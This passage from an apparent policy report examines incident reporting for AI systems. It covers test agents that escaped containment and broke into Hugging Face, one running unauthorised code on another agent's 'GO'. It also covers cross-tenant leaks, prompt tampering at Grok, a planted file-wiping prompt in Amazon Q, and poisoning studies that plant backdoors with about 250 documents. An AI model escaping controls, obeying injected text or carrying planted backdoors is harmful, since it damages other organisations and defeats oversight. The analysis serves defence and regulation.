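Arnold and Llerena object to the law's design as well as its threshold. The duty to report depends on whether a model used deception and whether catastrophic risk has risen, which a developer may need a long investigation to establish. They argue that the report should help produce this information. Even a compulsory report would have given the state little information, because existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

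### Whether the AI Act required a report

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article when they say that the Act's definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack, because it caused none of the four listed harms. Herbosch reaches the opposite conclusion about this incident, so the article shouldn't count as support for the view that OpenAI had no duty to report.

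The intrusion could fit the Act's list of harms in at least two ways. The damage to Hugging Face could count as serious harm to property, depending on how much the clean-up cost and whether stolen data counts as property. The intrusion could also count as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, a category with no severity requirement. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so if the agents took personal data, even a small amount might be enough. The unresolved question about Hugging Face's customers could therefore matter under the AI Act as well as the GDPR.

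The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading, though they aren't binding. Fischer and Presta report that the guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the company would have little reason to report under the Code if the Act didn't apply to its testing.

### The research exemption

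The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. According to MLex, the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear what happens when a supposedly closed test reaches real systems.

OpenAI would have a respectable argument for the exemption. It was testing a model it never planned to sell, on its own infrastructure, and it had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Gori told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. A research model that stays inside a laboratory does not obviously fit those concepts. On this view, OpenAI's notification was voluntary, at least for the research model.

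The opposing argument is that once agents are running code on Hugging Face's servers, the activity is taking place in the real world, whatever OpenAI intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. A defender of the exemption could reply that real-world testing means a planned trial, which this was not.

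The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they never release it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment did not provide enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered agents that escape.

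The Commission also told Soares that systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's large initial training run until its retirement. This may only mean that a provider who markets a model is also responsible for its earlier development, in which case OpenAI's research model would still be outside the Act unless internal use counts as market placement. The exemption is harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's July statement contrasts it with a "pre-release" model, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in some form. If it was on the EU market, OpenAI could hardly argue that the Act did not apply to the model at all.

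The narrower reading of the exemption seems better. There are good reasons to exempt experiments that affect only the laboratory running them, but they don't apply to an experiment that breaks into another company. Hugging Face would have been in the same position if the agents had come from a commercial product. Still, the text is ambiguous enough that a developer could contest this reading in court.

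### How governments and developers have responded

The EU's AI Office gained new enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies and began working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to MLex. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

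The AI Office's powers are also uncertain. Soares writes that it can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that it can't restrict models from the European market and can do no more than impose fines. The difference hardly matters for a research model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require preventive measures instead, such as cutting off internet access until a company has dealt with a safety problem.

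The United States has moved quickly, but mostly without legal requirements. After the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents in October, its Super Intelligence Force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report them, according to Hoefer. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation and detection to notifying affected organisations and the government.

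One recommended practice is for developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. OpenAI had repaired its systems in early July, but agents regained internet access almost immediately. Another is for developers to validate their monitors. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the evaluations that led to the intrusion. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of what the agents did.

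The Hugging Face intrusion is a clear example of what the agencies call a control incident, although one exchange between the agents could seem to fall under their exclusion of actions directed by an adversary. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then ran it after another agent posted the word "GO". The first agent treated untrusted text as an instruction, much as in a prompt injection. If the second agent counts as an adversarial source, the first agent's action might not be a control incident. Because no outsider directed the group, it makes more sense to assess the agents together, which the definition allows by referring to "one or more" of them.

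OpenAI has changed its own procedures too. When its monitoring produces one of the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule might have stopped the evaluation in June if the system had graded the alert as severe.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, proposes changing the law so that compulsory reports cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation, which neither California nor the EU now requires. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible. They would then have to produce a plan for fixing the failure and show that they had carried it out. GovAI also suggests testing "safe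 harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

### Every unauthorised access, or only serious cases

An alternative rule would require a developer to report whenever its AI system enters another organisation's system without permission. In many cases this would be much easier to apply than SB 53, because the developer wouldn't have to decide whether a model had deceived anyone or raised the risk of a catastrophe. It would need to know whether the owner had allowed the access, which it can often establish in a day.

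The victim often needs the report as well. Hugging Face spent days responding to an intruder it could not identify. An organisation in that position has to plan for the possibility that a criminal or a foreign government has its data, and the developer may be the only party that can tell it otherwise.

Small incidents can also be useful warnings. OpenAI's models reached RubyGems in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If the first incident had been reported promptly, a regulator might have asked how OpenAI was isolating its tests, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the later intrusion. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose incidents face more scrutiny than those that don't.

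The best argument for a severity threshold is the number of reports a state office would otherwise have to handle. OpenAI's review of the July incident found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services. The models only read data in two of the accounts. Such cases could become common as companies run more agents, and an office that received a detailed report on each would have less time for serious incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It is also sometimes unclear whether an agent had permission. Gemini appears to have treated the three companies as part of its test. A rule should therefore depend on whether the owner gave permission. If it depended on what the agent believed, developers would argue about that in every case.

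Hoefer points out that candid reports can also become evidence against the company. If every minor unauthorised access required a report, some companies might therefore look less carefully for it. Writing a report in a hurry could distract staff who are trying to stop an intrusion.

Most of these objections are about how much a company must report and how quickly, so they don't justify telling regulators nothing about smaller cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice when a full report would interfere with the response, with details to follow, and they would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. A workable rule could require the company to notify the system's owner promptly after any successful unauthorised entry. The company would also send the regulator a short notice if the agent gained control of a system, took non-public data or entered several organisations, and a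 periodic count of all other entries. Severity would then determine whether an independent investigation followed. The Hugging Face incident would clearly qualify for one, while the two accounts that the models only read would normally appear in the count.

This rule would not have covered what happened inside OpenAI in May and June if the agents had stayed on the company's own network. A company has a better claim to handle such events privately, since no outsider has lost anything yet. But agents that have defeated their developer's controls are a danger to other people's systems, so GovAI's proposal to include near misses would add most in these cases.

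A duty on developers also works only if they notice what their agents have done. Victims should be able to report to the same office, so that its staff can match an unexplained intrusion with a developer's account of a failed test. The staff will need better ways to identify agents to do this reliably. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack and still could not tell whose model was behind it.

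## Leaks between customers who share one AI system

An AI system can also pass one organisation's data to another when no person or agent has broken in. Many companies share a single service, and a small mistake in the code that keeps their data separate can put one company's documents into another's answers. This happened at the fictional vendor when its search code lost the client label and a Harrow customer received a Pellgate traveller's booking.

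### How a shared index keeps customers apart

During retrieval, the assistant compares lists of numbers called vectors. The shared index holds a vector for each passage of every client's documents, together with the passage's text and a label naming its owner. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *d*, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is close to 1 when the question and the passage are about similar things. The software copies the closest few passages, say five, into the model's input.

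A question about refunds scores highly against any refund policy, whether Harrow or Pellgate wrote it, so only the label keeps the two clients' passages apart. If the database applies the label during the search, it never considers Pellgate's passages for a Harrow question. If the vendor's own code applies it afterwards, the search has already returned other clients' passages, and they will reach the model if the code skips that one step.

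*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports that systems typically filter results after retrieving them. In its simulation of 1,000 queries, this method leaked data in two (0.2%), while filtering inside the database leaked none. With so few leaks, and with filter bugs included on purpose, the simulation does not provide an estimate for real services. It does illustrate the advantage of filtering inside the database, which is that the application never receives an unfiltered list.

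A tenant could also exploit a weak filter deliberately. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, describes a user who words a query so that its vector falls near another tenant's data. It cites Amazon's advice to use separate indexes or strict filters. Separate indexes cost more to run, and code that opens the wrong one could expose everything a client has stored. *SoK* (2026), which reviews privacy risks in retrieval systems, also suggests redacting sensitive details before indexing. Redaction still helps if every filter fails, but an assistant can't confirm a booking if the traveller's name has been removed from the document.

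### Other places where separation fails

Services often cache recent answers to avoid repeating work. If the cache matches questions by wording alone, a Pellgate customer who asks "How long do refunds take?" may get the answer the assistant gave a Harrow customer an hour earlier. The search filter can't prevent this, because the service returns a cached answer without running a search.

Memory can fail in the same way. Suppose the vendor files notes under a customer's email address without adding the client's name. A woman who buys pans from Harrow and holidays from Pellgate then has one combined set of notes, and Harrow's staff can read about her trip to Lisbon.

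Tool connections are riskier when they run under one account with broad access. If the assistant looks up orders with a credential that can read every client's orders, the order system will accept any request, even if the model has filled in the wrong client. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends that each request carry a token naming the client, and that every component check the token before it returns data. If the token names Harrow, the order system can then refuse to return a Pellgate record, even if the model has filled in Pellgate as the client.

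Leaks through training are the hardest to repair. If the vendor trains one model on all its clients' correspondence, the model may later reproduce parts of it for anyone. The trained weights don't record which client each piece of data came from, so a filter can't check ownership, and the vendor may have to retrain the model without the data.

Some leaks bypass the assistant. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1172* concerns a flaw in Meta's chatbot service that could have let one user view another's prompts and answers, reportedly because the identification numbers for prompts were guessable. Data can also leak through shared logs. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) proposes measuring leaks through logs and stolen database credentials separately from leaks through the model's answers. A vendor could pass every test of its assistant's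 replies and still let one client's support staff browse another client's conversations.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

An early public case came from ordinary software around the model. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, ChatGPT's servers cached user details and accessed the cache through a shared pool of connections. Each connection worked like two queues, with requests entering one and answers leaving the other.

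Suppose the server cancelled Anna's request after it had entered the first queue. Her answer still arrived, but nothing read it. When the server reused the connection for Ben, it took Anna's answer as his, even though the cache had stored every record under the right user. Usually the mismatch produced an error, but if Anna's data was of the type Ben's request expected, his page displayed it.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. A bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats. Over the next nine hours, it may also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI later added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it.

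This was a personal-data breach, and the language model had no part in causing it. It counts as an AI incident if "AI system" means the whole service rather than just the model. The broader definition seems better, because users typed their conversations into the service and could not have known which component would fail.

### The Asana connector of 2025

Asana sells project management software. On 1 May 2025 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Customers who opted in could ask a chatbot about their Asana projects in plain language.

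The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that on 4 June Asana found a bug in the server that could have let users of the connector see other organisations' projects, tasks and similar items. The bug appears to have been there since the release, so the exposure may have lasted almost five weeks. Asana reported no attack, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

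Asana took the server offline and corrected the code. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the public status updates, shows that from 5 June Asana described the interruption as maintenance. Asana first mentioned a bug in the updates on 16 June, the day it notified customers, and the server returned on 17 June. Jessica Lyons of The Register noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cause was a missing filter, a badly keyed cache or an account with too much access.

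TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, and attributes the first figure to a statement Asana made to BleepingComputer. That figure may include every customer at risk, since UpGuard says Asana notified every organisation with a user of the connector. The number whose data reached someone else could be far smaller, or zero.

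Asana later cited the flaw in its annual report as an example of a security incident, but said only that it had "potentially" made customers' data accessible to others. The GDPR's definition of a breach requires actual disclosure or access. If complete logs showed that no request had fetched another organisation's data, the bug would have been only a vulnerability. Without such logs, an operator should assume disclosure, because only the operator could have kept them. This assumption is particularly sensible for AI connectors, because an assistant may fetch another organisation's document while answering an ordinary question, whereas a file exposed on an ordinary website is disclosed only if somebody comes across it.

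### When a leak is a personal-data breach

Suppose a Pellgate employee asks the assistant for a price list to use as a template, and it attaches Harrow's wholesale prices. The prices don't identify anyone, so this is not a personal-data breach. It is an incident under NIS2 and on FISMA's wording, because Harrow's data has lost its confidentiality. Pellgate, a travel agency, has little use for the prices, and the OECD's definition might not cover the leak. The same compromise would be much more serious if the recipient were a rival kitchen shop.

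If the list includes the name and mobile number of Harrow's account manager, the leak is also a personal-data breach, although Harrow still cares about the prices. The risk to the manager is probably too small to require notifying the authority, but Harrow must still document the breach under Article 33. Many business files contain a name, so a vendor should check for personal data before deciding that data-protection law doesn't apply.

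A summary can reveal a secret without quoting the source. Suppose a Harrow manager asks for a travel agency in Leeds that could organise a conference in April. The assistant advises against Pellgate because its Leeds branch "won't be open by then". The closure is in a confidential Pellgate memo, and Pellgate's staff don't know about it yet. This is as much a breach of confidentiality as sending the memo would be, because the closure itself was confidential, not just the memo's wording. It would also be a personal-data breach if the answer revealed something about an identifiable person, such as the branch manager's redundancy.

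A leak is hard to prove because the assistant might have guessed about the closure or read about it in a local newspaper. An investigator should first check whether the memo was in the model's input. If it was, repeating the request several times with and without the memo will usually show whether the answer depended on it. If it wasn't, the investigator should check the cache, the memory and the training data before concluding that the assistant guessed.

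Suppose a Pellgate booking enters the model's input for a Harrow question, but the model answers using only Harrow's own documents. *Securing the Agent* (2026) would count this as a leak. It tests retrieval with queries designed to find another tenant's documents, and its "Cross-Tenant Leakage Rate" is the share of those queries that return at least one unauthorised passage, whatever the model then writes. *Burn-After-Use* uses the same name for how often a system discloses information across tenants. The same service could therefore score badly on the first measure and well on the second.

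One could argue that this was not a personal-data breach under the GDPR, because the vendor was already entitled to process the booking and no one outside the vendor saw it. But Pellgate had authorised the vendor to use the booking for Pellgate's business, not to answer Harrow's customers. The first argument seems stronger if the text never left the vendor. The vendor has to check this, because some products list the sources behind an answer or let clients inspect the full input, and a company that supplies the model may keep a copy.

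The vendor should record a compromise even if nobody saw the booking, because the filter failed. The traveller's booking stayed private only because the model happened not to use the passage, and it might use it when answering the next question.

### Why these leaks are hard to notice

Meghnagi and colleagues observed that a leak of this kind looks like any other successful request in the network traffic. Pellgate sees nothing unusual either, because its documents are still in place. The person who receives the leaked information may not recognise it as somebody else's, especially if the assistant has paraphrased it. Searching answers for copied sentences would miss the Leeds closure.

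Tests before release can also miss rare failures. *Securing the Agent* used 300 cross-tenant probes. If each probe had a 0.2% chance of exposing a leak, 300 would find at least one only 45% of the time, and a 95% chance would require about 1,500. A fault like ChatGPT's is even harder to reproduce because it appears only when requests are cancelled at the wrong moment.

Convincing reports of leaks can also turn out to be false. In May 2025 a researcher using the name requilence (2025) reported to OpenAI that a transcription model was returning other users' conversations. One response was a detailed financial analysis of an obscure Kazakh company. When asked for the same report without web access, ChatGPT replied that it had no such figures. The researcher took this as proof that the text came from a real user's session.

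OpenAI explained 48 days later that long audio files had reached the model as empty requests, and that the model had generated fictitious text in response. The researcher then noticed that most of the figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public records, and apologised. A plausible answer is therefore poor evidence of a leak until someone traces it to a real source.

Operators can detect many leaks more reliably by checking, before the model runs, that each retrieved passage is labelled as belonging to the client making the request. A mismatch should stop the request and alert staff. This check works no matter how the model later paraphrases the passage, but it fails if someone uploaded the document under the wrong client's name. The vendor can also plant an invented document in each client's collection and watch for it in other clients' requests.

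### Counting the customers affected

Companies often publish one number for several different things. The public accounts of the two older cases leave large gaps:

| What investigators need to count | Evidence that would settle it | ChatGPT, 2023 | Asana, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose data could have leaked | Dates of the faulty code and a list of who used the feature | 1.2% of paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window, for payment details | About 1,000 organisations |
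| Customers whose data entered someone else's request | Logs that give the requester and the owner of each retrieved or cached item | No figure published | No figure published |
| Customers whose data another person saw | The delivered answer and a record that someone opened it | "Extremely low", according to OpenAI | No indication that anyone did |

OpenAI compared several data sources to identify the people affected. It said that similar leaks might have occurred before 20 March, although it had not confirmed any. An operator therefore needs to establish when the fault began before it can trust any count of the people affected, and the date of the first complaint is not a reliable indication of when that was.

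Asana let customers request logs about their own users of the connector, and asked them to review what they had obtained and immediately delete anything belonging to another organisation. Deleting this material protects its owner but can destroy the best evidence of what leaked. It would be better to ask customers to stop using the material, record its title and when they accessed it, report both to the operator, and then delete it.

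### Who must tell whom

If personal data has leaked, the vendor must tell Pellgate without undue delay, and Pellgate decides whether to notify the authority and the travellers. The EDPB's guidelines treat a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has informed it, so Pellgate's 72 hours normally begin with the vendor's message. A slow vendor can therefore delay notice to the authority and the travellers without making Pellgate miss its deadline. Asana's customers, for example, heard about the bug 12 days after the company found it.

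Each additional supplier can add delay. In a well-documented example from 2026, intruders stole data from Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, though no customer received another's data. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that attackers struck a cloud company used by Fireworks on 23 October and reached Fireworks' machines the next day. The affected customers included Notion, a workplace software maker that used Fireworks to classify its users' AI chats.

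Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the rest of the chronology. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November about a small set of data, which Notion found to be artificial test material. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Fireworks did not warn until 6 November that the intruders might have taken customer data. It confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted customers the next day, 16 days after the intruders had reached Fireworks. The chronology doesn't establish when Fireworks knew what the intruders had taken, so it can't settle whether anyone was too slow.

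Notion's deletion was a natural precaution, but it came before anyone had told the company that real chats might be involved. If Fireworks had been unable to supply the affected dataset, the deletion might have removed the only way to identify the victims. According to Cornelißen, Fireworks had also promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion learned during the investigation that Fireworks had retained it. A company that relies on such a promise may leave the supplier out of its search for affected data.

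*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hack affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most of the transcripts were "unattributable", Notion's word for chats without a label naming the author or workspace. These chats could still contain personal data, since people mention colleagues and clients by name. But Notion contacted affected customers and let them review the data, so it must have had some way to match chats to workspaces. Its notice doesn't explain how.

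Confidential information that isn't personal has much weaker legal protection. If Harrow's price list reaches Pellgate, the GDPR doesn't entitle Harrow to be told. NIS2 may require the vendor to report a significant incident to the authorities, but the vendor's duty to inform customers covers incidents likely to disrupt the service, and here the service kept running. Harrow therefore depends mainly on its contract with the vendor. The contract should require the vendor to notify Harrow by a fixed deadline whenever another client's request retrieves Harrow's data, and should bind the vendor's suppliers to the same terms.

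The vendor also needs to tell Pellgate, the recipient, because Pellgate can't stop using a price list that it doesn't know belongs to somebody else. The vendor should tell Harrow what leaked, when, and how many organisations received it. Naming Pellgate is more delicate, since Pellgate's questions to the assistant are also confidential. But if the recipient is a direct competitor, Harrow has a good claim to know who it is, because Harrow may need to change its prices before the competitor uses the leaked ones.

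## Tampering with models, training data and operating rules

Someone can also damage an AI system by changing what it does, without taking any data. For example, an outsider might edit Harrow's system prompt so that the assistant tells every customer that kettles are not refundable. Customers would then get answers that Harrow never approved, even though no data had leaked and the service was still running.

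This is a failure of integrity but not a personal-data breach, because a returns policy, like most filters and system prompts, contains no personal data. Agent memory is the main exception. It often holds notes about customers, so an unauthorised change to it can be a personal-data breach. Even then, the breach rules address the risk to the customer, not the harm to Harrow if a false note leads the assistant to overpay refunds. FISMA and NIS2 can cover an altered prompt, just as they cover the contractor's change to the refund limit.

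### Changes without valid authority

Tampering is best defined as a change that somebody makes without valid authority, and having access to a system doesn't by itself confer that authority. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a post in which Babuschkin added that the employee hadn't asked anyone at the company for confirmation.

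The employee evidently had the access needed to edit the prompt, so a definition limited to break-ins would miss this case. The edit was tampering if xAI required approval for such changes. If xAI let any engineer edit the prompt without approval, the employee had the authority to do it and the fault was in the company's rules. It isn't clear from Babuschkin's post whether xAI required approval. The employee's good intentions matter for discipline, but not for whether the change was approved.

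Strictly, this definition also covers an engineer who corrects a spelling mistake without review. A company could reasonably log such an edit without opening an incident, but the engineer is a poor judge of whether an edit is trivial. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. A quick test of the assistant before and after the edit is a better guide than the engineer's judgement.

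Authority depends on the organisation's rules as well as on seniority. If the vendor's chief executive orders an engineer to skip a compulsory second review, the change is still unauthorised unless the rules let the chief executive waive the review. A company could exploit this by giving its executives unlimited authority in writing, so that nothing they ordered would count as tampering. That is a good reason not to make tampering the only ground for reporting a harmful change.

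### What can be altered

The parts of an AI system differ greatly in how quickly someone can change them. This table runs from the slowest to the fastest:

| Part | Who can change it | Typical effect | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Staff, data suppliers, and anyone who publishes text that a developer later collects | A hidden response to a trigger phrase, or a slight bias towards some claim | As long as the model is in use, though further training may weaken it | Remove the data and retrain from a version that predates it |
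| Weights | Anyone who can fine-tune the model or write to its storage | Almost anything that training can produce, such as weaker refusals | Until someone replaces the file | Restore a trusted copy |
| Third-party components | The supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier | Malicious code, or a backdoor in a supplied model | Until every customer has updated | Withdraw the component and rebuild whatever customers derived from it |
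| Document store | Anyone who can upload or edit documents | Wrong answers on particular subjects, with a source that appears to support them | Until someone corrects the document | Restore the document, re-index it and clear cached answers |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose messages the agent may save | Odd behaviour towards one user or on one task, perhaps weeks later | Until someone deletes the note | Delete the note and any later notes based on it |
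| Filters and system prompt | Staff, and anyone who has their credentials | A sudden change in many conversations at once | Often only hours, because people notice | Restore the last approved version |

Restoring the system doesn't reverse what it did in the meantime. If the contractor's £5,000 refund limit had stayed in place for a week, resetting it would not have recovered the money refunded during that week.

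An attacker can poison a document by changing a fact, without adding any instructions for the assistant. If somebody changes the waiting time in Harrow's pressure-cooker manual from twenty minutes to two, the assistant can follow all its rules and still give dangerous advice. A prompt-injection filter will miss the change because the false sentence looks like any other sentence in a manual.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that incident reports document both reads and writes to an agent's memory, to help identify tampering. The write shows where a false entry came from, and the reads show which later decisions it could have affected. CoSAI has separate response playbooks for poisoned training data, memory and document stores.

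A developer who trains a new model to imitate a third-party one can unknowingly copy a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, a 2026 paper on image models, found that a backdoor could pass to the new model even when the developer used only clean images. An investigator who inspected those images would find nothing wrong with them. The transfer may fail if the images don't include the kind that sets off the backdoor.

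### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers had long assumed the attacker did, which would make large models hard to poison because developers train them on far more text.

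Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, received either half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

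The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger indicated noticeable gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's (about 420,000 out of 260 billion). The larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but it learned the backdoor from the same number of examples.

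In a second experiment, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

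The study's largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive a commercial model's safety training, and in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set at all, since someone with one page sure to be included could make that page longer.

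### What later studies found

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) investigated that problem of access in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by estimating how often a comment on a public web page would end up in training data. They used simulations to avoid posting on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. That would be a lot of work by hand but is feasible with automated posting.

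It seems right to call deliberate poisoning through such a comment tampering, although this is debatable because the attacker may be allowed to post it and the developer's own software collects it. A developer who gathers public text has not agreed to include text written to plant a hidden behaviour, much as the Harrow employee who asked the assistant to follow a supplier's guide had not agreed to every step in it. An honest but mistaken web page seems better treated as a data-quality problem. The compromise begins when the poisoned text enters the training set. Counting every hostile comment as an incident would be even less useful than counting every hostile email, because almost none would reach a model.

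In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors could survive safety training and produce more complex behaviour. They poisoned the early training of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the early training data. With the more effective kind of poisoned text, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% to 92.7% of test prompts, depending on the trigger.

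A much smaller dose of 2,500 poisoned documents was far less effective. In a single run, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study did. The models and training methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the view that harmful actions are harder to plant than gibberish. A 1.4% success rate might still be enough for an attacker if the poisoned agent runs on thousands of machines.

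The two 2026 studies found different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another. After clean instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in their smallest model, but under 15% remained in one roughly ten times larger. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary training examples can correct a general preference but never include the trigger for a backdoor. Neither study tested models of commercial size.

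Adding clean data does not reliably remove the effect of poisoning either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data could strengthen its effect, depending on the clean examples used. When those were only general instruction data, the planted behaviour disappeared. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied how a model's performance on clean text declines as the share of poisoned data rises. The finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage therefore applies to backdoors, but not to every kind of damage.

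### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Czopek describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer that never mentioned baseball.

In an explanation reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing prompts without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had reversed the change by 15 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*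 (2025).

On xAI's account, this was tampering, whether or not the person was entitled to use the system. It would fit NIS2's definition of an incident but not the GDPR's definition of a breach. The OECD's definition is harder to apply because misleading political replies might harm communities, but it would be difficult to say how much harm these did.

xAI didn't name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the change avoided review. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that it was unauthorised. That is not a reason to disbelieve xAI, but any company embarrassed by a change it had approved would have a motive to describe it the same way. Grok itself told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible. This is very weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without having any record of what happened.

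The extent of the effects is also uncertain. In the same week, Grok produced answers that questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the altered prompt was the cause.

### Amazon's coding extension, July 2025

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that an outsider added a malicious prompt to the extension's public code repository on 13 July 2025, and that Amazon released it to users in version 1.84.0 four days later. The prompt told the assistant to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding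 Agent*.

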